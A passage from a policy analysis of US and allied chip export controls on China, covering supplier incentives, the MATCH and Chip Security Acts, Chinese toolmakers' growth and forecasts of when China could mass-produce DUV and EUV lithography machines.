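American toolmakers did much the same under stricter rules. At Lam Research, China's share of revenue rose from 26% in fiscal 2023 to 42% in fiscal 2024. In October 2025 the US House Select Committee on China reported that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment in 2024 from the five largest toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron. That was 66% more than in 2022 and about 39% of the five firms' combined sales. The committee blamed gaps between American, Dutch and Japanese rules, which let foreign toolmakers supply some Chinese companies that American ones could not. It did not find that the sales broke the law.

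None of the five seems to have held back sales out of fear of creating competitors. They sold what the rules allowed, and Chinese factories bought more as the rules tightened.

### Lawful sales, stockpiling, servicing and evasion

Most of this trade was ordinary business, because the rules ban only tools above a certain performance and sales to certain factories, so a Chinese company making older chips could keep buying. Nvidia also sold what the rules allowed. After October 2022 it sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its best processors with slower connections between chips, and when new rules covered those too, it designed the H20. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the quarter to October 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

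Some of the lawful trade was stockpiling. The Dutch government announced its plans in March 2023, the rules took effect in September, and ASML could use licences it already held until the end of the year. Buyers had about nine months to order machines they might otherwise have bought later. China imported roughly 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. The *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), published by the Vandenberg Coalition, a foreign-policy group that wants tighter controls, reports hundreds of immersion machines from the Netherlands but gives no dates.

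Stockpiling would explain why China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen by more than half, but so would the AI boom, which brought ASML large orders from customers outside China. The share may rise again. Faisal reports that ASML has told investors to expect about 20% for the whole of 2026. If ASML's sales are about equal in the two halves of the year, China's share would have to be about 24% in the second half to reach that figure.

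ASML and Tokyo Electron also earn money from servicing machines they have already sold. They keep engineers at Chinese factories to calibrate machines, replace parts and prevent breakdowns, and ChinaTalk reports that they are still allowed to do this at factories known to make advanced chips. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam are not. A servicing ban would therefore cost ASML and Tokyo Electron income from machines they sold legally years ago. Unlike a ban on new sales, it would also reduce the value of the machines China has stockpiled.

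Evasion is the smallest part of the equipment trade but probably a larger part of the trade in AI chips. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chair, described three routes: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and Chinese developers who use American chips remotely in places such as Singapore and Malaysia (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Earlier rules mostly did not forbid remote use. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman 2026) reports that Huang told the committee he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but said that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Senators signalled that their investigation would continue.

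Nvidia gets paid when the first buyer takes delivery, so it earns as much from a chip that later reaches China illegally as from any other. Apart from the risk of penalties and damage to its reputation, it has little financial reason to find out where its chips end up. Chinese owners also have reasons to hide what chips they have. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that the controls may have made them more secretive, particularly if they were using smuggled chips.

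### Whether suppliers replaced their lost customers

The best study of what export controls cost suppliers is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report that covers many American industries. It matches American lists of restricted Chinese companies with records of who supplied them, then compares those suppliers with similar American companies that had no restricted customers.

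The suppliers stopped selling to the restricted companies, as Washington intended, but struggled to find new customers at home or in politically friendly countries. In the weeks around an announcement, their shares fell about 2.5% relative to the comparison group, an average loss of $857 million per supplier and $130 billion in total. Their profitability and employment also fell.

Suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any list. *Export Restrictions Have Real Costs for U.S. Companies, Report Finds*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, attributes the reluctance to take on new Chinese customers to worry that they might pass technology on to restricted firms. The toolmakers did the opposite, which suggests that many companies respond to legal risk more cautiously than ASML or Lam.

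The difference probably comes from how much Chinese business each had to lose. Chinese orders for chipmaking tools were large enough to justify a careful legal department. A company with a few small Chinese accounts could reasonably decide they were not worth the trouble.

Nvidia's experience also differs from the average in the New York study. China's share of its revenue fell from 13% in the year to January 2025 to about 2% in the quarter to October 2026, but by then its total revenue had doubled in a year. Nvidia did not need to look for replacement customers because others were already waiting to buy every chip. Controls cost a supplier much less during a shortage, which may partly explain why Nvidia or ASML appears to tolerate them.

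Suppliers say that lost sales also mean less research. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) argues this using an economic model in which losing Chinese customers cuts American chipmakers' revenue and so their research spending. ITIF's funders include technology companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study by Andreas Schumacher for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that found no negative effect on innovation across thirty firms. An observed result is usually better evidence than a model, but Schumacher published in 2024, when many equipment makers were earning more from China than ever. If the harm comes from lost revenue, a study of those years was unlikely to find much.

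### Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools

Besides lithography machines, a chip factory relies mainly on etching tools, which carve the printed pattern into the wafer, and deposition tools, which lay down thin films of material. Three Chinese companies stand out. Naura makes both kinds, along with cleaning equipment and furnaces. AMEC, whose founder had worked at Applied Materials, started in etching and LED tools. Piotech specialises in deposition. The table gives their revenue in billions of yuan, from their annual reports.

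| Company | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naura | 6.1 | 9.7 | 14.7 | 22.1 | 29.8 |
| AMEC | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| Piotech | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| Total | 8.8 | 13.6 | 21.1 | 31.1 | 43.0 |
| Growth on previous year | | 55% | 55% | 47% | 38% |

Together they sold almost five times as much in 2024 as in 2020, but they did not grow faster after October 2022, when the US restricted chipmaking tools across the whole country. Their sales had already grown by 55% in 2021.

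This is evidence against the view that the 2022 rules created these companies, but export controls may still have contributed to their growth. By 2021 the US had already cut off Huawei and restricted SMIC, so every Chinese chipmaker had reason to worry that it would be next. Growth rates also tend to fall as companies get bigger, so the later rules may have sustained growth that would otherwise have slowed sooner.

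ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require. The tools may process fewer wafers an hour, and Chinese toolmakers could not immediately replace all of Tokyo Electron's machines. Chinese lithography is much further behind.

Competition from outside the coalition has already eroded the chokepoints in etching and deposition considerably. No single firm ever controlled these tools, since Applied Materials, Lam and Tokyo Electron all make them, and the knowledge needed to build them was spread among many more engineers than the knowledge needed for an EUV machine.

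### Do the controls create competitors?

ASML and Nvidia have argued against export controls on China for years. In January 2023 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China could not buy lithography machines it would develop its own, though this would take time. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the chip controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Both men were defending large businesses. The restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip alone were going to cost the company $8 billion in sales in one quarter.

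Some independent evidence supports these claims, including the rise in Chinese firms' research spending that Clayton and colleagues found. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also cites work by Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch on Chinese companies that "design out" American parts, which makes the controls less effective over time. A factory that has rebuilt its process around Naura's tools may not switch back when Lam gets a licence.

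The counterargument is that China was going to build its own chip industry anyway. It founded a national chip investment fund in 2014, and the Chinese equipment maker AMEC dates from 2004. Those who argue this tend to be politicians and policy groups that want tighter controls. They don't sell to China, so they lose nothing by treating suppliers' sales there as unimportant.

The recent loosening of the rules is a better test than either side's arguments. Washington allowed sales of the H20 to China in 2025, and then of the H200. If export controls had been the main obstacle to Nvidia's sales in China, those sales should have recovered. But according to Faisal, Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling licensed H200s. China's earlier restrictions on Nvidia's chips probably explain much of this, since by 2025 at least, Beijing cared more about supporting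 its own suppliers than about getting the H200.

That result doesn't prove that Beijing would have felt the same without the controls, since six years of restrictions may have convinced it. But it does undercut Nvidia's conclusion that selling again would restore China's dependence. By contrast, Chinese factories bought every lithography machine they could get in 2023 and 2024, so ASML's sales still displace Chinese alternatives in a way that Nvidia's may not.

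The controls probably sped up the growth of toolmakers that Beijing was already subsidizing, but nobody can separate the effect of the controls from that of the subsidies.

### Nvidia and location checks

Location checks would restrict Nvidia less than a sales ban, because it could keep selling to everyone it may lawfully supply, but Nvidia still opposed them. The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. That August, Nvidia's chief security officer argued against building back doors or kill switches into chips. Nvidia had a commercial reason to say so publicly, because China's internet regulator had summoned it days earlier to explain whether the H20 contained any.

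In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

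Nvidia changed its policy on 30 November 2026, the day before Huang was due to appear before Congress. It will require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, software that reports where each processor is. The Next Web's *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (2026) says the tool covers more than 100,000 processors so far, about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count.

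The customer runs this software, so a smuggler can leave it off. It is more useful against a registered cloud company that quietly resells some of its chips, because the company would have to explain why those chips had stopped reporting. The bill may not require much more. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March would accept periodic inspections instead of location signals. An owner who can predict an inspection can move the evidence beforehand.

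Nvidia gave way when it had little left to protect in China and a lot to lose in Washington. A government that wants on-chip monitoring may be more likely to win a supplier's cooperation by asking at such a moment than by showing that the technology works.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress in April 2026, is mainly meant to make Dutch and Japanese controls as strict as American ones. According to the Senate sponsor's summary (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026), Chinese companies get around the rules through subsidiaries, and allies sell tools and services that American firms may not.

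The U.S. House version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), covers every immersion DUV machine, whatever its performance, and several kinds of etching and deposition tool. For other equipment, the controls need not apply if officials find that China already makes a comparable product in high volume. This limits the damage to suppliers in markets where a ban would achieve little.

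The bill counts remote software updates, training and even advice on maintenance as servicing. It would exempt factories that foreign companies already own in China.

It would also cut Chinese toolmakers off from parts made with American technology. A Western company that sells valves or lasers to Naura helps a rival of Lam, but it has an incentive to sell because it gains another customer. The provision targets this incentive, which also helped newcomers in solar cells and display panels.

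Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules, and officials could extend this once by up to 90 days. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the deadline would fall on 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the extension. Washington would then apply its own rules to any ally that had not complied, on the ground that the machines contain or depend on American technology. Chinese factories would have five to eight months to stockpile before then. The drafters expected stockpiling, since officials who grant an extension must report what they have done to prevent it. The act would expire after five years.

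FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the servicing ban, says it could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk is more doubtful, because many of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's engineers in China are Chinese and could stay and work for the factories. Replacement parts would be harder to get, but the Chinese company RSLaser might supply light sources, and unauthorised dealers already sell many other parts. A lithography machine that broke down permanently would still be very difficult to replace.

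The Dutch government rejects the MATCH Act because it wants to decide its own export policy and protect ASML, Europe's most valuable listed company. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that "We will not simply be told what to do" and that he would ask Washington not to enforce the act (Stan, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, 2026).

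Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers four days later, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in reporting a split, but it was relaying Politico's reporting. Zeiss, ASML's mirror supplier, warned that the measures could disrupt supply chains.

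Allies have defied such rules before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk argues that the chip dispute is less serious because it threatens particular companies rather than energy supplies, and the Dutch and Japanese have been negotiating over these controls for years.

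By July, Senate leaders planned to attach the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. The last of the three would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell processors to China for at least 18 months. The White House opposed all three bills in August, according to Semafor. Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the Senate leaders needed, agreed on 3 December. By then negotiators had softened the servicing ban to let ASML service restricted machines with American permission.

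The outcome was in doubt again five days later, when Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said the MATCH Act was too broad and might be left out of the defence bill. In that case, he said, Congress would return to it in 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). As of 8 December 2026 the act had not become law, and Sjoerdsma was travelling to Washington to argue against it.

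### Measures that would change the incentives

Aligning export controls among allies addresses only one of suppliers' complaints, that the controls help their competitors in allied countries. Suppose a Chinese factory wants $100 million of etching tools. If only Lam is barred from selling, Tokyo Electron gets the order and can spend the profit on research that helps it beat Lam elsewhere. If both are barred, Lam no longer loses ground to Tokyo Electron, but Tokyo Electron loses the $100 million order, and China's AMEC gets whatever part it can fill. American toolmakers therefore have good reason to lobby for alignment, and ASML and Tokyo Electron have good reason to fight it, but alignment gives none of them a reason to want the controls themselves.

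Compensation would address the loss itself. Under the House bill, officials would only assess possible incentives for allies, while the Senate version puts more weight on them. ASML keeps roughly half of its revenue as gross profit, so losing $9 billion of annual sales would cost it about $4.5 billion of that profit each year, or $22.5 billion over the five years of the act. By comparison, the largest American chip grant, to Intel, was $7.9 billion.

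The actual loss might be much lower while the AI boom lasts. If ASML can sell a machine meant for Shanghai to a factory in Texas at the same price, it loses only the servicing income and perhaps a few months. Coalition governments could help by committing to buy the machines for the factories they already subsidise. These purchases would leave the Dutch government with a smaller commercial interest to defend, though they would not make ASML a supporter of the controls.

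Under the H200 arrangement, the US government takes 25% of the revenue as a licence fee. A chip that sells for $100 and costs $30 to make normally earns Nvidia $70, but with the fee it earns $45. While chips are scarce, Nvidia would rather sell to someone else and earn the full $70, so the fee makes it serve Chinese buyers last. Once chips are plentiful, Nvidia will sell China as many as the licence allows, because each still earns $45. The fee would have to reach 70% to remove its profit.

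Fees also give the government a reason to approve sales, which is a problem when it is supposed to refuse dangerous ones. They would make more sense as a way to fund compensation. A government that followed the strategy of allowing chip sales while withholding machines could use fees on the chips to pay toolmakers for the machines they may not sell. That funding would depend on continued sales of licensed chips to China, and by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 there.

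## Forecasts and measured progress: how fast a rival lithography industry could emerge

Chinese toolmakers can already supply much of the equipment in an advanced chip factory, but the factories still depend on ASML's machines to print the chips. How long the coalition keeps control of chipmaking therefore depends largely on when Chinese companies can build lithography machines in quantity.

In June 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, and The Substrate, a publication (not the X-ray lithography start-up Substrate), published the most detailed public forecast. They estimated when Chinese immersion DUV machines that can make 7-nanometre chips, and Chinese EUV machines that can make 5-nanometre chips, would enter large-scale commercial use. They chose large-scale use as the threshold because a toolmaker can have working machines for many years before factories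 can rely on them, as ASML did with EUV from 2006 to 2019.

### Counting forward from ASML's history

The forecasters used ASML's history as their guide because it is the only company that has taken EUV from prototype to mass production, and it also sells nearly all immersion machines. For their industry-level method, they took the time the world's chip industry needed to go from first work on a technology to mass production and added it to the year China began. For their product-level method, they judged which old ASML machine China's best machine most resembles and added the time it took to get from that ASML machine to mass production.

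The relevant Chinese companies for immersion DUV are SMEE, a state-backed lithography company founded in 2002, and Yuliangsheng, a Huawei-linked start-up whose prototype SMIC began testing in 2025.

| Machine and method | Time it took the first time | Added to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry-level | First research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018): 30 years | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
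| DUV, industry-level | ASML's first commercial DUV machine (1991) to 2018: 27 years | SMEE's first comparable machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| DUV, product-level | ASML's 2007 machines to its first 7 nm-capable model (2015): 8 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| DUV, product-level | ASML's 2007 machines to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018): 11 years | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, industry-level | EUV LLC (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020): 23 years | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
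| EUV, industry-level | The same 23 years | Huawei's move into chip equipment, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, product-level | ASML's 2008 demonstration machine to 2020: 12 years | Chinese EUV prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV, product-level | ASML's 2006 demonstration machine to 2020: 14 years | Chinese EUV prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The middle of the range is about 2035 for immersion DUV by either method. For EUV it is 2041 by the industry-level method and 2038 by the product-level method. The forecasters recommend starting from the mid-2030s for immersion DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, and think anyone who expects either milestone in the 2020s needs a strong justification. The 2033 date is only for the first capable machine, so 2036 fits their definition of the milestone better.

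The industry-level dates for DUV rely heavily on SMEE, which is a poor guide to timing. Its 2011 machine earned about $50 million before the company dropped it for lack of interest, and Yuliangsheng, which started only in 2022, has apparently overtaken SMEE. SMEE's founding date is therefore probably of little use in predicting when Yuliangsheng's machines will be ready.

The product-level dates depend on how old an ASML machine the Chinese one is judged to resemble. In September 2026 an analyst at the bank UBS put Chinese lithography at roughly ASML's level in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. The Financial Times had compared the machine at SMIC with an ASML model that the AI Futures Project dates to 2009. Counting from 2026, the same method gives 2037 to 2040 on the UBS view and 2032 to 2035 on the other, so two reasonable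 readings of the same machine differ by five years.

ASML's pace also reflected its customers' schedules. Chipmakers went through several generations between 2007 and 2018, and none needed a machine for 7-nanometre chips in 2007. SMIC already makes such chips on ASML's machines, so a Chinese toolmaker has a customer that knows the process and wants the machine now. This is a reason to favour the earlier half of the DUV range, but it doesn't apply to EUV, which no Chinese factory has used.

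### What could move the dates

The AI Futures Project lists several reasons why China might develop EUV lithography faster than ASML did. ASML had to choose between competing approaches, and spent time on xenon as the source of EUV light before it settled on tin. China can skip that step because the basic method is now public. China may also have a bigger market. ASML's early EUV customers wanted tens of machines a year, mostly to make smartphone chips, whereas Chinese firms trying to catch up in AI might want more than 100.

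China could also avoid ASML's method. Tsinghua University is developing an EUV source that uses a particle accelerator, and it has reportedly received money for a test site. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), the accelerator ring would be 100 to 150 metres around, and the project is still academic.

AI may matter more than any of these. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, and coding agents can already help write it. More capable systems could replace some physical experiments with simulations, automate laboratories, or learn more from each experiment. The forecasters call this a large source of uncertainty, and their base dates don't account for it.

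As a rough calculation, suppose that in 2028 nine years of work on EUV remain, so it would finish in 2037, and that a third of that work is software and simulation. If AI made that third ten times faster and didn't affect the rest, the work would take 6.3 years and finish in 2034. If AI also made the physical work 1.5 times as fast, it would finish in 2032. Even very good AI saves only a few years unless it speeds up the building and testing of hardware. Controls on AI chips reduce this speedup somewhat, since Chinese engineers need computing power to run such systems.

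The reasons for delay mostly concern the machine maker's suppliers and customers. Zeiss and Trumpf led the world in optics and lasers before they worked on EUV, while many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of university and state research. Chinese chipmakers are also less experienced partners than TSMC was. If a factory's yield is already low, its engineers may struggle to tell whether the lithography machine or some other step ruined a wafer. Export controls on other advanced tools make this worse by limiting how many advanced test wafers China can process.

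### What other forecasters expected

In 2021 CSET asked seven semiconductor experts when China would develop an internationally competitive lithography industry, a much vaguer milestone than the one the AI Futures Project chose. The experts' view of the obstacles has held up better than the question. They rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to foreign machines combined.

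RAND, an American research organisation, put more precise questions to a crowd of volunteer forecasters in late 2024. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024) required a speed of 140 wafers an hour, about half that of a leading ASML machine, by 1 January 2026, and the crowd gave this a 37% chance. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024) required 90 wafers an hour by 1 January 2030, and the crowd gave this a 45% chance. Research and demonstration machines did not count.

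The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024) shows that the crowd had been at 25% and 32% about four weeks before the questions closed. Nothing suggests that a Chinese company met the DUV threshold in time, so the crowd moved in the wrong direction on that question. A single miss at 37% is weak evidence against the crowd's forecasting, though, because an event with a 37% chance usually doesn't happen.

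RAND also put the questions to an expert panel using the Delphi method, in which panellists typically give forecasts, see one another's reasoning and revise. RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, published in May 2026, compares the two groups. The panel was slightly more accurate, according to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly (2026), and put more weight on how little time China had. Only the DUV deadline had passed by then, so the accuracy comparison presumably rests on one result.

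Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a much earlier date. In August 2025, the median answer from 27 forecasters to *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* was November 2027. The machine must be "fully functional" to count, a condition that a single prototype might meet many years before mass production.

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. His EUV prediction may not be far more optimistic than the AI Futures Project's forecast, depending on how mature the 2030 machines are. If they resembled ASML's first full prototype of 2010 and China then matched ASML's pace, large-scale use would come in 2040. If they resembled the production model that ASML began shipping in 2017, it would come in 2033.

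### Events since late 2025

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had completed an EUV prototype early that year. More than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on the programme, which Huawei coordinates. The machine produces EUV light, but as of August 2026 there was no report that it had exposed a wafer. Beijing wants it to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

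China had begun making immersion DUV machines by July 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The report names the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with the roughly 130 a year that ASML ships. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were due to receive the first ones.

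The AI Futures Project's forecast, then barely a month old, was about 7-nanometre production at scale, whereas this news was about first machines that factories were to use to check that they work on a production line. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) mistakenly presented one as refuting the other. The forecasters had also reported Yuliangsheng's aim of mass production "as early as 2027" and assumed such a machine would resemble ASML's 2009 model. If Aishengna's machine is that good, it is about a year early, and the product-level range moves from 2033–2036 to 2032–2035.

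In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up founded two years earlier, exhibited an EUV light source. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the company's product page lists a low-power source with output above 15 watts, but it is unclear whether that model was the one on display. Exhibition staff said that 90% of the system was domestic and that mass production was three to five years away. That estimate covers only the light source. TMTPost's *厚度决定速度* reports that Chinese brokers put the light source at 15 to 20% of a lithography machine's value.

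ASML's own engineers started below 10 watts, so 15 watts is real progress, but it is far below what a factory needs. In 2018, ASML needed 250 watts to print 125 wafers an hour. At the same ratio, 15 watts would print seven or eight wafers an hour, and reaching RAND's threshold of 90 wafers an hour would take 180 watts. A group in Harbin has reached around 100 watts with a different kind of source, but Langdao does not state where in the system it measured its output, so such figures are hard to compare.

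ASML is also improving its EUV light sources. Its best industrial source produces 600 watts, and it has demonstrated 1,000, as Bits&Chips' *ASML hits 1000 W in EUV source proof of concept* reports. heise online's *EUV Lithography* says the 1,000-watt source should be ready for mass production by 2030.

Chinese announcements also deserve some skepticism. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that local governments, universities and companies compete for Beijing's money and attention, and gain from exaggerating their progress. In Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suggests another motive, persuading Washington that its restrictions are pointless. ASML and Nvidia have made much the same argument about the restrictions, for their own reasons.

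The table sets the main forecasts against these events.

| Forecast | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese media, 2025: Huawei starts EUV trial production in 2025 and mass production in 2026 | Contradicted. The known prototype had not printed a chip by August 2026 |
| RAND's crowd: 37% chance of fast Chinese DUV machines before 2026 | Did not happen |
| RAND's crowd: 45% chance of fast Chinese EUV machines before 2030 | Open, but looks much too high |
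| Metaculus: EUV machine by November 2027 | Open, and depends on what counts as "fully functional" |
| Patel: fully domestic DUV and pre-commercial EUV by 2030 | Open. DUV production has begun, but with imported parts |
| AI Futures Project: mid-2030s for DUV, late 2030s for EUV | Stands, with DUV perhaps a year earlier |
| Experts in Jo's article: no viable EUV machine within ten years | Stands |

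The 45% estimate looks too high because ASML took 10 to 12 years to get from its demonstration machines to 125 wafers an hour. China would have to make most of the same progress within five years of its 2025 prototype.

Tom's Hardware suggests watching for three results that would count strongly against the later dates: production wafers from an Aishengna machine with published speed and yield, delivery of close to 20 machines in 2027, and a first exposed wafer from the Shenzhen prototype before 2028.

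### From a working machine to a working factory

Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says in Liu (2026), *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, that delivering a machine is much easier than running one around the clock for a year. Langdao lists more than 100 hours of continuous operation, or about four days. Higher power makes reliability harder. Tin from the light source gradually coats the mirror that collects the light, so factories must replace the mirror regularly. A source that ruins its mirror too quickly may be too expensive to run even if it is bright enough.

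Speed is just as important. ASML's flagship immersion machines print 330 wafers an hour and align each layer with the last to within 2.5 nanometres. Nobody has published either figure for Aishengna's machine. If it ran at half ASML's speed, the 20 machines planned for 2027 would process as many wafers as ten of ASML's.

Alignment matters most when factories use DUV for the finest layers, because they have to build up each one from several exposures. Suppose a chip has ten such layers, each needing one EUV exposure or four DUV exposures, and every exposure ruins 1% of the chips. With EUV, about 90% would survive these steps. With DUV, the work would take 40 exposures instead of ten, and 67% would survive. A less precise machine ruins more chips at every exposure, and at a loss of 3%, only 30% would survive the DUV steps.

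SMIC faces this problem even with ASML's machines. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* that China has used DUV to approach the 5-nanometre class, but with larger chips, lower yields and longer production times. Experts cited in the article doubt that going further would be economic. A government might accept these drawbacks anyway if it wanted the chips badly enough.

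At 20 machines a year, Aishengna would take nine years to match the roughly 180 DUV machines China imported between 2021 and 2024. The first machine therefore gives China some insurance against losing foreign supplies, but it doesn't let Chinese factories expand quickly.

Chinese factories may not want Chinese lithography machines. SMEE has sold very few of its more advanced ones, and a Chinese executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". A factory that can buy from ASML gets better yields and more wafers. Low sales in turn make it harder for SMEE to improve its machines enough to attract buyers, because toolmakers improve their machines mainly by seeing what goes wrong in real production.

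Beijing is trying to break the trap by requiring new factory capacity to get at least half of its equipment from domestic suppliers. The rule seems to guarantee less demand for the new lithography machines than Tom's Hardware thinks, because a factory could presumably meet it with Chinese etching, deposition and cleaning tools and still import its lithography. Domestic suppliers made 35% of the equipment that Chinese factories bought in 2025 but only 18% of the lithography equipment, mostly for older chips and packaging.

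The analysts in Liu's article think ASML's position is safe unless the United States steps in. The MATCH Act could help Beijing if it left Chinese factories no choice but to work with Aishengna.

The Chinese machines also depend on Japan for many critical components, and delays in getting components limited production in 2026 to about five machines. Factories need foreign materials too. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the light-sensitive coatings for the main kinds of DUV machine and have barely begun research on coatings for EUV. The Japanese government could therefore restrict the parts and coatings that a Chinese lithography industry would initially need. The coalition would lose ASML's monopoly but keep some control further upstream, at least until China replaced those suppliers as well.

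### China's AI chips today

China doesn't need its own lithography machines to make AI chips, because it already has ASML's. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimate that China has several hundred DUV machines. They say these will almost certainly be able to print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026, which Huawei will package into AI accelerators. (A die is a single piece of silicon, and an accelerator may contain more than one.)

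Comparing this output with Nvidia's requires some assumptions. If "millions" means three million dies and each accelerator uses two, China could make about 1.5 million accelerators in the year. If Nvidia's revenue per processor, including its share of the surrounding equipment, was $50,000 to $100,000, its $107.6 billion of data-centre sales in the quarter to October 2026 came from 1.1 to 2.2 million processors. China's output for the year would then equal two to four months of Nvidia's sales.

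The gap in computing power is probably wider. Without EUV, Huawei's chips are less efficient than the ones TSMC makes for Nvidia, and the calculation leaves out Google's, Amazon's and AMD's processors. US controls also limit Huawei's access to high-bandwidth memory, so a memory shortage may limit the number of finished accelerators even if China can print enough processors.

Observers draw opposite conclusions from this. American Affairs argues that the chokepoint strategy has failed, citing about 2,000 companies and 30 lithography organisations centred on Huawei. In *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (2026), Fedasiuk and Torres say that the controls slowed China but that older machines are now letting it narrow the gap. Their reading fits the evidence better, because the number of organisations measures only effort, and none of them had put a Chinese lithography machine into volume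 production of advanced chips by late 2026.

Even so, 1.5 million accelerators a year is far more than the tens of thousands of chips needed to train a leading model, so this delay would not be enough for a treaty to halt dangerous AI development.

### What suppliers contributed

Suppliers' commercial incentives explain most of China's current AI chip output. CSIS notes that China made its well-known 7-nanometre chips on DUV machines it had stockpiled from ASML. Chinese engineers can also take these machines apart to learn how they work.

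Suppliers contributed less, and more indirectly, to the Chinese machines. The Japanese companies that sell parts for Aishengna's DUV machines are the clearest example of suppliers gaining a new customer by helping an old customer's rival. The builders of the EUV prototype, however, reportedly got foreign parts on second-hand markets, not from suppliers looking for a new customer.

ASML also unintentionally trained some of the people who now compete with it. Lin Nan worked there from 2015 to 2021 and now leads a Chinese team developing an EUV source. People in the Shenzhen project told Reuters that the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" to build without former ASML employees. This supports the view of CSET's experts, who had ranked skilled people first among China's needs. SMIC benefited in the same way when Liang Mong Song, a veteran of TSMC and Samsung, joined with a group of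 engineers.

The state paid for most of the rest. The third phase of its chip investment fund has about $48 billion, and lithography is one of its targets. Two state-owned shareholders also backed Aishengna with 7 billion yuan of registered capital. Without this money, few private investors would have supported a machine that Chinese factories didn't want.

The effect of espionage is the hardest to measure. The AI Futures Project reports that China has hacked ASML and related institutions several times, and that a former employee took trade secrets to China, a theft ASML said was probably not material to its business. Stolen designs would help more with copying parts from drawings than with keeping a machine running, which engineers learn in a factory.

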